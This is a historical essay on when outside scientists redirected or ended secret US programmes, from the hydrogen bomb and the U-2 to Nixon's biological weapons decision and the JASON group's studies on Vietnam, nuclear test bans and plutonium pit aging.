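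In March 1951 Ulam and Teller found a better design. Earlier designs had relied on an atomic bomb to heat the fuel. In the new one, X-rays from the atomic bomb would compress the fuel to a very high density. Oppenheimer supported the design and later called it "technically sweet". In 1949 the advisers had written that their views came "in large part" from the technical nature of the Super, and the new design removed that part of their case. Bethe, who had publicly opposed the weapon and hoped it would prove impossible, began to work on it.

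The second attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb came in 1952, from a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament that Acheson had set up to study the long-term prospects for arms control. Its members included Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA, and Bundy was its secretary. To Acheson's surprise, the panel tried to stop the first full-scale test, due that autumn, and to have all such tests banned. The members reasoned that nobody could develop a hydrogen bomb without testing it, so an agreement not to test would keep both the United States and the Soviet Union from having one. They thought the Soviets would have much less reason to agree once the United States had tested.

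Bush had worried about this since early in the year and took his case to Acheson privately. Acheson would not try to change the plan, and nobody asked Truman to postpone the test for the sake of an agreement. By then the design looked sound, and the Joint Chiefs and Acheson wanted the weapon. Henry Smyth, a physicist on the commission who had opposed the Super in 1949, was suggesting ways to use the test for propaganda.

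The test took place on 1 November 1952, three days before the presidential election. Sources disagree about whether Truman wanted to delay it until after the vote. Bundy writes that Truman saw the idea as letting politics affect national security. Galison and Bernstein, writing later, say that he tried to arrange a short delay and gave up when the commission's advisers said it would be too wasteful. On either account, even a delay of a few days was unobtainable, and Bush and his colleagues were asking for an indefinite one.

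### Was a chance missed?

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory that Teller had campaigned for, compared the American and Soviet tests in his book *The Advisors* and concluded that the United States could safely have followed the committee's advice. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. York argued that even if the United States had done nothing until the 1953 test, it would have had time to match the Soviet programme, and its much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime.

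Bundy accepts the technical argument but thinks no president could have survived politically if he had renounced the weapon and the Soviets had then appeared to be ahead. York also had the benefit of hindsight. In 1949 American officials knew very little about Soviet progress, and the Soviet atomic test had just shown that their estimates could be wrong by years.

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options in front of him, but should have had a third. The United States could have proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, while continuing its theoretical research. This was close to what Fermi and Rabi had suggested. The proposal would have needed more work, for example on how to treat tests of the booster, which the committee wanted and which also used fusion. Nobody did that work, and Truman never considered the idea.

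It is unclear whether Stalin would have accepted a test ban, and there is no evidence that the Soviet government hesitated before starting its own programme. Galison and Bernstein call Truman's decision "virtually inevitable" given his own inclinations, his worry about Congress and the public, and his respect for Acheson. They doubt that the physicists' arguments on either side made a decisive difference. Their account is convincing for the decision Truman faced, but it is weaker evidence of how he would have responded to a test ban, which he never had to consider. If York is right that the United States could safely wait, offering a ban would have carried little risk, though the offer would probably still have failed.

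### Oppenheimer's clearance

The Super's supporters continued to distrust Oppenheimer after they had won. In the spring of 1952, four chemists wrote to Truman as part of a campaign to deny Oppenheimer another term on the committee. One of them was Farrington Daniels, who had run the Chicago poll in 1945. Teller told the FBI that he hoped Oppenheimer would lose all his military advisory posts. Truman did not reappoint Oppenheimer, Conant or DuBridge when their terms ended that summer.

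Strauss became chairman of the commission in 1953. That November William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. A board held hearings the next spring. All eight witnesses against Oppenheimer had supported the bomb in 1949. Teller told the board that he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understood better, and therefore trust more". On 28 June 1954 the commission ruled that Oppenheimer was a security risk and ended his clearance.

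Teller also testified that the weapon could have been ready about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given it moral support in 1945. There is some evidence that the advisers slowed the work. In March 1950 the director of Los Alamos complained that it was hard to recruit physicists because Oppenheimer, Bethe and others were unenthusiastic. Bethe answered such charges by arguing that the programme had needed a new idea, that nobody could have predicted when it would come, and that more staff would not have helped. If he was right, the advisers' reluctance made little difference to the date of the first test.

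The Oppenheimer case gave other advisers good reason to be careful. Gordon Gray, who chaired the board, said Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb was irrelevant. But he also wrote that anyone who advised on such matters should genuinely believe that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". As Bundy points out, President Eisenhower would have been unfit to advise his own government by that standard. Advisers who read Gray's opinion could reasonably conclude that honest advice against a weapon might later be treated as evidence that they were unreliable.

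It is harder to show that advisers became quieter. Many scientists defended Oppenheimer at the hearing, including several who had supported the Super. Arthur Compton, another former supporter, asked the White House in March 1954 to halt hydrogen bomb tests. The advisory committee also continued its work. Its minutes show that it met on 27 May, with Rabi in the chair, while the case was still undecided (General Advisory Committee, 1954). It met again in July, two weeks after the ruling, for weapon briefings at Los Alamos (General Advisory Committee, 1954). After Sputnik, Eisenhower gave outside scientists closer access to the president than Oppenheimer's committee had had.

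By May 1954, however, only two of the eight men who signed the 1949 report were still on the committee: Rabi and Oliver Buckley, the former head of Bell Laboratories. The other members now included John von Neumann and Willard Libby, who had both supported the Super in 1949, and Eugene Wigner, who had leaned towards Teller's view.

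## When did outside scientists redirect or end a secret programme?

Scientists clearly redirected the US spy plane programme. In November 1954, less than five months after Oppenheimer lost his clearance, Eisenhower approved a secret plane that a small group of scientists had urged on him and the Air Force had already rejected. Scientists also helped to end the US biological weapons programme, which President Nixon gave up in 1969. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had been studying and opposing biological weapons since 1963, but Nixon had several other reasons to act, so it is much harder to say how much difference scientists made.

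### The aircraft the Air Force turned down

In the early 1950s American officials knew very little about Soviet forces. According to *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's declassified history of its spy planes, analysts relied on prisoners returning from Soviet captivity and on wartime German photographs that reached only as far east as the Urals. From 1950 Soviet fighters attacked aircraft that came near the border.

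An aircraft that flew high enough might be safe, because the best Soviet fighter struggled to reach 45,000 feet. In 1953 the Air Force asked three companies to study designs for high-altitude reconnaissance. Lockheed heard about the competition and in March 1954 submitted its own design, the CL-282, which became the U-2.

Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's best designer, had essentially built a glider with a jet engine. Above 70,000 feet the air is so thin that a jet produces only about 6 per cent of its sea-level thrust, so the aircraft had to be very light, with wings that provided a lot of lift. Johnson gave it long, narrow wings and replaced the wheels with skis. He designed the frame to withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity, less than half the military standard of 5.33.

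General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, walked out of a briefing on the design and said he was not interested in a plane without wheels or guns. On 7 June the Air Force rejected the design because it had only one engine, was too unusual, and would compete with a modified bomber the service had already chosen. The Air Force also chose a new twin-engine aircraft from Bell, the X-16. Its officers wanted an aircraft they could use in both war and peacetime, but the strength and armour needed for war added weight, which reduced how high an aircraft could fly.

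Some officials still preferred Lockheed's design. In May Trevor Gardner, the Air Force's civilian head of research, and two colleagues had suggested it to Philip Strong of the CIA's scientific intelligence office. Strong liked the idea but could not commit the agency. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, preferred human spies and did not want to take over military projects.

### Land's group goes to the president

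Gardner also helped to start the inquiry that rescued the design. The RAND Corporation had warned in a study that a Soviet surprise attack might destroy 85 per cent of the American bomber force. Lee DuBridge, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, now chaired a government science advisory committee, and Gardner complained to him that it was ignoring such dangers. The committee's members went to Eisenhower, who told them on 27 March 1954 that he was worried too and asked for their advice.

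In July Eisenhower authorised James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to recruit what became the Technological Capabilities Panel. Killian brought in 42 scientists and divided most of them into groups on attack, defence and intelligence. Over 20 weeks they had 307 briefings, visits and meetings.

Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, led the intelligence group. He liked committees small enough to fit into a taxi, and his had only five other members, including James Baker, a Harvard expert on camera lenses. Land later recalled that generals and admirals in charge of intelligence could not answer the group's questions. Soon after Land arrived in Washington in August, Strong showed him a drawing of the Lockheed aircraft. Land telephoned Baker and said, "Jim, I think I have the plane you are after."

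Land and Baker could recognise the design's value quickly because they had worked on the problem for years. Both had contributed to the 1952 Beacon Hill study, which recommended aircraft able to fly over the Soviet Union with little risk of interception. They later sat on an Air Force panel that Baker chaired. One of its members, the engineer Allen Donovan, worked out that any aircraft with several engines and a standard military frame would be too heavy to fly above 65,000 feet. He visited Lockheed in August, and on 24 September he persuaded the panel that Johnson's design was the only one that would work.

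Donovan's panel supported Lockheed's aircraft, but this did not help Lockheed because the panel reported to the Air Force, which had already made its choice and had not told the panel about the competition. Secrecy had also kept the panel from learning about a British flight over a Soviet missile range. Baker knew about the flight but could not tell the other members, who lacked the clearance. Land's group, however, could reach the president through Killian. The two panels shared members and supported the same aircraft, so their different results are good evidence that access to the president mattered.

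By October Land's group had planned a complete system with new cameras and film. They wanted the aircraft to be unarmed and flown by CIA civilians, because they feared a military flight over Soviet territory could start a war. When they proposed this to Dulles late that month, he was reluctant, and Land came away thinking Dulles somehow considered overflights unfair.

In early November Land and Killian took the proposal to Eisenhower. According to Killian's memoirs, the president asked many hard questions and then approved the development, provided that it did not get caught up in Defense Department bureaucracy or rivalry between the services.

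Land wrote to Dulles on 5 November. He argued that the CIA should assert its "first right to pioneer in scientific techniques for collecting intelligence" and enclosed a plan to have the aircraft operating within 20 months for $22 million. In papers the CIA later released, he also recommended a permanent task force that would include Air Force staff. Land was not trying to exclude the Air Force, and could not have, because the project needed its engines and pilots.

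The Air Force came to support the project later that month. On 18 November its head of development, General Donald Putt, met 15 of the panel's scientists. Major John Seaberg, who had helped to reject the design, told them that the engine in Johnson's design was not good enough but that the aircraft would be competitive if it used the same engine as its rivals. This removed one of the main technical objections, and by then the Air Force also knew that Eisenhower supported the project. The next day, Air Force and CIA leaders agreed to run it jointly.

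The Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1954) lists no scientist among those present when Eisenhower gave his formal approval on 24 November. The participants were the Secretaries of State and Defense, Dulles, and Air Force leaders. They asked for thirty aircraft, costing about $35 million, and Eisenhower agreed. The first U-2 took off by accident during a high-speed taxi test on 1 August 1955 and made its first planned flight three days later.

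### What the scientists added

Eisenhower would probably have had some kind of high-altitude spy plane without Land's group. The Air Force was already building one. In November 1954 the Intelligence Advisory Committee, the heads of the main intelligence offices, called aerial photography the most feasible additional way to learn about Soviet preparations for an attack. Dulles told Eisenhower in CIA's *Reconnaissance* (1954) that Killian, Land and their colleagues had "independently arrived" at essentially the same conclusion as the intelligence agencies.

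Dulles's account is fair about the need for overflights, since he had asked the Air Force to photograph a Soviet missile range that spring. But he resisted having the CIA run them until Land and Killian went over his head. Even in his memorandum of 24 November, he proposed starting with a modified Canberra, a British-designed bomber, and adding a specially designed aircraft later.

The scientists got the Lockheed design built and put the CIA in charge. They also saved time, because Bell did not expect to finish its first X-16 before the spring of 1956. Gardner and his colleagues had suggested both the aircraft and the agency months before Land did, but they could not persuade the generals or Dulles, and Land's group took their idea to someone who could approve it.

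The scientists could get around the Air Force partly because the CIA gave them another way to build the aircraft. Dulles could spend a reserve fund for covert work without the usual paperwork. His agency also let Lockheed work to a list of what the aircraft had to do, instead of the Air Force's detailed technical specifications. If the Air Force had paid for the aircraft and managed the contract, its officers would have had many more chances to delay it or add the weight back.

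Pedlow and Welzenbach give the Air Force's refusal and Eisenhower's wish for civilian control as reasons for the CIA's new role, but they credit the scientists' determination "above all". The CIA had few documents from before the project began, so this part of their history depends heavily on interviews recorded about thirty years later. Pedlow and Welzenbach could not establish the date of Land and Killian's meeting with Eisenhower. However, the June rejection and Land's November letter both date from the time and support the main story.

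The group wrongly told Dulles that the U-2 had a good chance of avoiding detection. Soviet radar had improved since the war, and the Soviet government protested after the first flights over its territory in July 1956. The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, and Eisenhower ended the flights over Soviet territory. By then the photographs had helped show that the Soviet Union did not have the large bomber force Americans had feared.

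### Science advisers in the White House

The success of Killian's panel gave its members lasting standing. The CIA reported in *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel* that it had created a permanent scientific board, largely from former panel members. Land chaired it for ten years. In 1957 Eisenhower turned DuBridge's old committee into the President's Science Advisory Committee and made Killian his first special assistant for science and technology.

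Killian now did more than give advice. In *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, General Andrew Goodpaster recorded that Eisenhower asked Killian to draft "a series of decisions" that would put the missile programme under central direction. When Killian asked whether the Secretary of Defense should study how to do this, Eisenhower agreed but wanted the scientific conclusions to be clear. At another meeting, Goodpaster noted, Killian presented the Secretary of Defense's request for new research projects, and Eisenhower gave general approval.

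The rest of the President's Science Advisory Committee worked through panels. One panel spent several months on surprise attack and heard briefings alongside the government's own working group. Unlike Bohr and Szilard, a scientist on such a panel could question officials while they were still forming a policy and then report to someone who saw the president regularly.

But the arrangement depended on the president. Eisenhower liked to use scientists as a check on the military services, and his successors needed the committee less. The committee was still active in 1969, when Nixon reviewed American policy on chemical and biological weapons.

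### Meselson's six years

Meselson, a molecular biologist known for an experiment on how DNA copies itself, spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in Washington. He chose to study chemical and biological weapons and had the clearance to visit Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland. He later recalled that when he asked his guide why the army wanted anthrax, the guide said it was much cheaper than nuclear weapons.

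This convinced Meselson that the programme was a mistake. Only a few rich countries could afford nuclear weapons, and the United States had more of them than anyone. If the United States developed a cheap weapon that could kill on a similar scale and showed that it worked, it would be helping poorer countries to threaten Americans. Officials could accept this argument without trusting the Soviet Union or putting morality ahead of security, which the arguments against the hydrogen bomb had seemed to require.

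Back at Harvard, Meselson helped organise a petition to President Johnson, which about 5,000 scientists had signed by early 1967. They asked for a review of policy, a promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first, and an end to the use of chemicals against people and crops in Vietnam. Johnson did not change the policy, but Meselson continued to brief officials and members of Congress.

Meselson gained a much better route to the president in January 1969, when Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger's staff organised the reviews from which Nixon chose his policies. Meselson had also spent several years working on a subject that few senior officials had studied.

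The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Meselson circulated the paper privately in September 1969, during the review and about two months before Nixon's decision. The United States had signed the protocol but had not ratified it.

### The review of 1969

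Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969, and Kissinger ordered one on 28 May. Nixon later said, in the statement reproduced in Dilemma X's *Remembering yesteryear* (2013), that there had been no such review in over 15 years and that the programmes "lacked definition and direction". An old programme that officials had not recently had to defend was probably easier to challenge than one they had just chosen.

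The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the main product of the review, reached the White House in November. It kept chemical and biological weapons strictly separate, although officials and the public often discussed them together, so Nixon could consider giving up one without the other. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee under the physician Ivan Bennett had also studied the subject and recommended ending the offensive biological programme and destroying its stocks.

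Tucker's *President Nixon's decision to renounce the U.S. offensive biological weapons program* describes a divided Pentagon. Laird, the Secretary of Defense, was willing to keep only defensive research, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate with biological weapons. Nixon could therefore side with both the scientists and his Secretary of Defense, whereas Truman's Secretary of Defense and Joint Chiefs had agreed with each other on the hydrogen bomb.

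On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defences such as vaccines. He also promised that the country would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons.

### Why Nixon gave them up

The National Security Archive points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, so historians have to judge its causes from official papers and the recollections of less powerful people.

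Public pressure explains much of the timing. In 1968 nerve gas from an army test in Utah killed thousands of sheep. The following year Congress and the press attacked the army's plan to dump old chemical weapons at sea, and a nerve gas leak injured Americans at a base on Okinawa. The use of herbicides in Vietnam was also drawing criticism at home and abroad. This pressure gave Laird good reason to want a new policy before Congress imposed one.

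But all these complaints were about chemical weapons, and Nixon gave up biological ones. He probably chose them because they were easier to do without. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and a commander could not be sure how far a disease would spread. The United States could also threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who used germs, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled that Nixon gave this as a reason for not needing biological weapons.

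However, secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, as Tucker notes in *Biological warfare*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of a history of the programme. He finds it plausible that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in hostile countries, and that Nixon wanted to mislead those countries into thinking such weapons were not worth having.

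If Tucker is right, this cause is hard to separate from Meselson's influence, because Meselson had been making the same argument about cheap weapons since 1963, though planners could have thought of it without him. Still, his argument explains the decision better than public anger about dead sheep does, because it shows why a government with nuclear weapons would want to stop developing biological ones.

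The limits of the decision also help show what moved Nixon. The draft of the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum* (1969) called for sending the Geneva Protocol to the Senate with a statement of how the United States interpreted it. The government held that the treaty allowed tear gas and herbicides in war. The 5,000 petitioners had wanted an end to the use of such chemicals in Vietnam, where the military valued them, but did not get it. The dispute over this interpretation delayed Senate approval of the protocol until December 1974.

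Meselson probably did not cause the review, which Laird wanted for his own reasons. Without the scientists, Nixon might still have cut the programme or promised not to use biological weapons first. It is less certain that he would have renounced the weapons completely and destroyed the stocks, because the Joint Chiefs opposed this. Meselson and Bennett's panel gave Kissinger and Laird a respectable security argument for doing so, which may have been decisive.

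### The argument about toxins

The evidence for Meselson's influence is stronger for the next decision, which concerned toxins. Nixon had not mentioned them in November, and Tucker calls them "a major loose end". Toxins are poisons that living things make, such as the one that causes botulism. The army made them by growing bacteria, but it could treat them as chemical weapons because they are not alive and cannot spread from person to person.

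Officials considered keeping all toxins, keeping only those that chemists could make without bacteria, or giving them all up. In January 1970 Meselson privately circulated a paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", arguing for giving them all up. If the army had kept growing bacteria for their poisons, other countries would have had trouble believing that the biological programme was over. On 14 February Nixon renounced toxins as weapons, however they were made.

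Meselson's paper addressed a narrow question, reached officials while they were still considering it, and matched what Nixon chose. Members of Congress had also noticed the omission, so Meselson was not alone in pressing for a change. But the question was technical and drew little public attention, so an expert could influence the answer more.

The renunciation made it easier to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and possession of such weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) assesses the American decision, including its unintended consequences. Meselson had argued that the United States was better off without these weapons whatever other countries did, so by his reasoning the Soviet violation does not make the decision a mistake.

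### The end of the President's Science Advisory Committee

While Bennett's panel was advising the White House on biological weapons, other scientists connected with the committee were opposing Nixon in public. Killian and his successor as science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, spoke against the administration's missile defence system before Congress in 1969. The Senate upheld the system by a single vote that August, and a treaty with the Soviet Union limited such systems three years later. Garwin's testimony against the supersonic transport was more galling to the administration because he was still a member of the committee. Congress stopped funding the aircraft in 1971.

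Nixon abolished the committee and the post of science adviser in 1973. Many scientists saw this as punishment for the dissent, and it probably was in part. Nixon was also cutting the number of White House offices, and he distrusted academics, many of whom opposed the Vietnam War. He could stop consulting the committee without permission from Congress because its role was to advise him.

The dissenters had some influence on Congress, but their colleagues lost the kind of access that had helped Land and Bennett's panel. Congress created a new White House science office in 1976, but presidents did not have a comparable standing committee of outside scientists again until 1990.

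## What did the JASON group change?

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with high security clearances, has outlasted the President's Science Advisory Committee by more than fifty years, despite having much less standing. The committee worked for the president, whereas JASON works for whichever government agency pays for a study. The agency can follow the advice, ignore it or keep it secret. Some JASON studies affected decisions, usually when an official or Congress wanted the answer to a narrow technical question. The members had much less control over how the government used their work.

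### How the group works

The fullest account of JASON is *The Secret History of the JASONs*, for which the science writer Ann Finkbeiner interviewed 36 members, roughly half the membership according to Aftergood (2006). About 20 physicists founded the group in January 1960, after the launch of Sputnik had made the Pentagon eager to recruit scientists younger than the Manhattan Project's veterans. A founder's wife suggested the name, after the Greek hero who led the Argonauts.

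*JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) explains how the group has stayed independent. JASON's own leaders choose new members, who can stay as long as they like unless the leaders ask them to go. Members meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, to answer questions from five to ten agencies. The questions have to be specific, and members answer them with equations and arguments from basic science. They say they do not advise on policy. Half to three-quarters of their studies are secret.

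Each study is quick, but members need years of preparation. In 2011 Gerald Joyce, a biochemist about to become the group's head, had been a member for 14 years, which was less than the median. He said it took that long to learn "who's on the chess board" and how things get done in government.

Agencies value JASON because its members have little to gain from a particular answer. The Pentagon picks its other scientific advisers, and many of them come from the defence industry. One official told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology was like throwing raw meat to a lion. The Pentagon ended an army project to build an electric rail gun after JASON advised that making one small enough for a tank would require too many unlikely advances. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article by the government watchdog POGO, reports that a State Department official paid JASON $20,000 to review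 a proposed "hafnium bomb". Its backers said it would put the power of a small atomic bomb into a hand grenade. JASON found fatal flaws, and Congress soon stopped the programme.

These examples come from members and satisfied customers, so they cannot show how often JASON's advice changes anything. The group does not formally track what happens to its reports, and most of them go to secret programmes, where their effects are hard to trace.

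### The sensor barrier in Vietnam

By 1966 JASON had concluded that the American bombing of North Vietnam was futile, because the North Vietnamese repaired the damage as fast as the bombers caused it. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wanted an alternative and was considering a physical barrier across the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths that carried troops and supplies to the south.

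According to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington*, members spent that summer studying reconnaissance reports, interviews with prisoners, and documents, including French colonial records from the 1890s. They decided that a physical barrier would not work, and Richard Garwin listed more than 30 ways to defeat one. They proposed sensors instead. Aircraft would scatter small noisemakers along the trails, and detectors in the trees would pick up the sound when someone set one off. An aircraft circling overhead would relay the signal to a computer centre, where operators would work out the enemy's position and call in an air strike. The system would cost up to $1 billion.

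McNamara flew to Cape Cod to talk to the JASON members and approved the system, although military leaders were sceptical or hostile. The members thought the design needed more study and wanted him to move more slowly. The sensors turned out to be unreliable, and the Air Force disliked having a computer operator tell it what to bomb.

The barrier was meant to reduce the violence, according to *The Jasons* (Panofsky, 2006), a review of Finkbeiner's book by a physicist who had belonged to the group since 1965. The military never fully deployed it. The Air Force instead used the sensors to support its continued bombing, which JASON's members had hoped to replace. The sensors also helped relieve Khe Sanh, a remote base where about 20,000 North Vietnamese troops had surrounded 5,000 Marines in January 1968. A Marine officer later told Congress that American casualties there would have been twice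 as high without them.

JASON clearly influenced McNamara's decision. It advised him in person before he had made up his mind, and he chose its plan despite strong objections. He might have built a barrier without JASON, since he was already interested in one, but he would probably not have chosen this design.

The members had much less effect on the bombing itself. They persuaded Secretary of Defense McNamara that the campaign was failing, and he copied lines from a JASON report into a memorandum telling President Johnson so. But the decision was Johnson's, and he did not end the bombing until November 1968, after McNamara had left office.

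### Did a JASON study keep nuclear weapons out of Vietnam?

In the spring of 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior military figure with close ties to Johnson say that it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time". According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, the remark appalled Dyson and three other JASON members, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright. They decided to study what nuclear weapons could do in the Vietnam War, although the Pentagon had not asked them to.

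Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, dealt mainly with military consequences. They assumed that the war would stay in the region and that the superpowers would not attack each other directly. They looked at possible targets and calculated that it would take thousands of bombs a year to keep a strip of land radioactive enough to stop people crossing it. They also considered what might happen if the Soviet Union or China gave North Vietnam nuclear weapons. American troops were concentrated in large bases, which an enemy could attack with a bomb hidden in a truck. In the worst case, they thought, the United States would lose almost all its ability to fight in Vietnam. They added that the political effects of using nuclear weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic" (quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical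 Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*).

The study was less neutral than it looked. Weinberg later admitted that its conclusions were much what the four had expected. He said he would not have helped write it if he had expected different conclusions, for ethical reasons that they left out of the report. His admission does not make the calculations wrong, but it means that the four were trying to prevent an outcome they opposed as well as to answer a question.

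More than thirty years later, two people close to JASON credited the study with a large influence. Seymour Deitchman, who spent 28 years at the institute that then managed the group, said in 2003 that as far as he knew, talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam stopped after the report. Gordon MacDonald, a JASON member, recalled that it had a major effect on Johnson and McNamara.

The documents support a more modest claim about the report's influence. On the first page, in an excerpt published by the Nautilus Institute, the four authors wrote that military experts and the public already widely agreed that nuclear weapons would bring no military advantage that outweighed the political damage. If that was true, the report had few people left to persuade. In *JASON's Tactical Lessons*, Levi credits the report with helping to shelve the idea, but concedes that nobody knows how seriously officials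 had considered it. In an interview for Web of Stories, Dyson named the officer as Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and said he could not tell whether Taylor had meant it. Dyson had hoped only that the report would strengthen the case against the idea if someone in the Pentagon read it.

Deitchman was also wrong that talk of using nuclear weapons stopped. According to the defence website 19FortyFive, the military drew up a secret plan in 1968, Operation Fracture Jaw, to use them around Khe Sanh. Johnson cancelled it as soon as he found out. He may have had the JASON study in mind, but he had plenty of other reasons to refuse.

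The evidence that the study reached Johnson or McNamara is mainly MacDonald's memory. The United States did not use nuclear weapons, as the authors wanted, but it very likely would not have used them anyway. The study's clearest political use came much later. The Nautilus Institute, a research group in California, waited 19 years for the Pentagon to answer its request for the report, and published it on 9 March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. The next day, a senator cited it in a speech against the first use of nuclear weapons (Congressional Record, 2003).

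### A complete ban on nuclear tests

JASON has worked on nuclear test bans since its founding. Early members studied how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and whether a country could hide a test by setting it off in a large cave. By 1995 the United States was negotiating a treaty to ban tests altogether, and one of the main questions was whether the treaty should still allow very small ones. Some officials wanted to keep these to check that old weapons still worked.

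JASON concluded that the United States could judge its weapons reliable without testing them. It also found, as Panofsky explains, that a ban on tests of any nuclear yield would harm American security no more than a ban that allowed explosions too small for other countries to detect. If so, the United States would lose little by giving up small tests too, and negotiators would not have to agree on a size limit for permitted tests.

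JASON finished its summary in August 1995, in time for President Clinton's decision that month to support a "zero-yield" treaty. The decision matched JASON's advice, and Clinton signed such a treaty the following year.

Finkbeiner writes that the study allowed Clinton's administration to sign the treaty. That is reasonable, although Clinton already wanted a test ban and the directors of the weapons laboratories had also assured him that they could maintain the weapons without tests. JASON probably had most influence on the choice between a complete ban and one that allowed small tests. Its judgement was useful because its members did not work for the laboratories and had a long record on the subject. This is probably the best example of JASON's influence on a major decision, although Clinton was already leaning towards its answer.

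### How long does plutonium last?

A country that stops testing nuclear weapons has to know whether its old ones still work. The main worry is the pit, the plutonium core that ordinary explosives compress to start the nuclear explosion. Plutonium's radioactive decay gradually damages the metal. If pits wore out after a few decades, the United States would need a factory to make new ones, and the case for designing new warheads would be stronger.

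In 2005 Congress asked JASON to assess the weapons laboratories' work on how long pits last. The members had already begun hearing briefings from Los Alamos and Livermore, and they heard the final ones in June 2006. They reviewed the laboratories' methods, including their statistics and their use of data from old underground tests. They concluded that most types of pit had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years". The laboratories had ways of dealing with the rest.

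Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal* credits this finding with reducing the pressure to make pits on a large scale for some time. The finding also weakened the case for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that the George W. Bush administration wanted. Finkbeiner writes that a JASON study helped to doom that programme, but she does not say which one. It could well be the pit review, which removed one reason for replacing the old weapons, but JASON's 2007 review of the new warhead itself may also have contributed.

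Congress, which had requested the review and controlled the funding, received it while the warhead was still under discussion. It is less clear what would have happened without the review, because Congress could have learned the main result from the weapons laboratories. A letter published by Senator Warren's office quotes the laboratories' 2006 finding that aging gave no cause for near-term concern. JASON mainly made the result harder to dispute, because its members had no stake in the weapons programme.

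The later history of JASON's work on plutonium pits shows how much control the sponsor keeps. In 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, adopted a plan to make 80 pits a year. Congress asked JASON for a new assessment, but the subject was too large for one summer, so JASON, the NNSA and Senate staff agreed to start with a short letter. In the two-page letter, written in 2019, JASON urged the government to re-establish pit production "expeditiously". According to Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, the NNSA used the letter to help justify its plans, although the letter contained no new estimate of how long pits last.

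JASON finished the full study in March 2026. When the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, requested the unclassified summary, the NNSA blacked out everything after the title page. One of the group's scientists asked in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) whether the agency was suppressing findings that went against its programme. The NNSA released the summary on 7 August but still withheld the full report.

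JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not cast doubt on present weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) cited this finding as evidence against making new pits. But JASON also recommended building the capacity to make pits in case problems appeared later. JASON's findings weaken the claim that aging makes new pits urgent, but they do not show that the United States can do without a factory.

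### The price of access

The Vietnam work became public in the early 1970s, partly because the leaked Pentagon Papers mentioned the group. Protesters called members "baby killers" outside their homes and shouted them down at conferences. Someone set fire to one member's garage, and someone painted "war criminal" on the street outside another's house. At Columbia University, 49 faculty members signed a petition demanding that their colleagues leave either JASON or the university. Many members quietly left JASON.

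Secrecy made it hard for JASON members to defend themselves. The text of the 1967 nuclear study was secret, but its title and authors were not, and Dyson recalled that it looked bad to friends in France and Italy. In a commentary for the Nautilus Institute, one of the four authors complained that he could not explain its contents until the government declassified it. The four had written it to argue against nuclear weapons, but for more than thirty years people could suspect that they had recommended them.

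The members also disagreed about the war. The same commentary describes some who treated it as a military problem that their skills might help solve, others who thought it a nasty business best ended by winning, and others who wanted nothing to do with it. Panofsky believed that most members favoured arms control and hoped that objective analysis would make military policy more rational. Many of them nevertheless disliked the policies of the institution they were helping.

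Finkbeiner illustrates their dilemma with a joke. Three people, one of them a physicist, are sentenced to the guillotine. The blade sticks for the first two, and they go free. The physicist looks up and says, "I think I can tell you what's wrong with it." Panofsky thought the comparison with JASON might not be too remote, and it fits the sensor barrier well. He also noted that Finkbeiner left some stories unfinished because her interviewees wanted her to, so her account probably understates their doubts.

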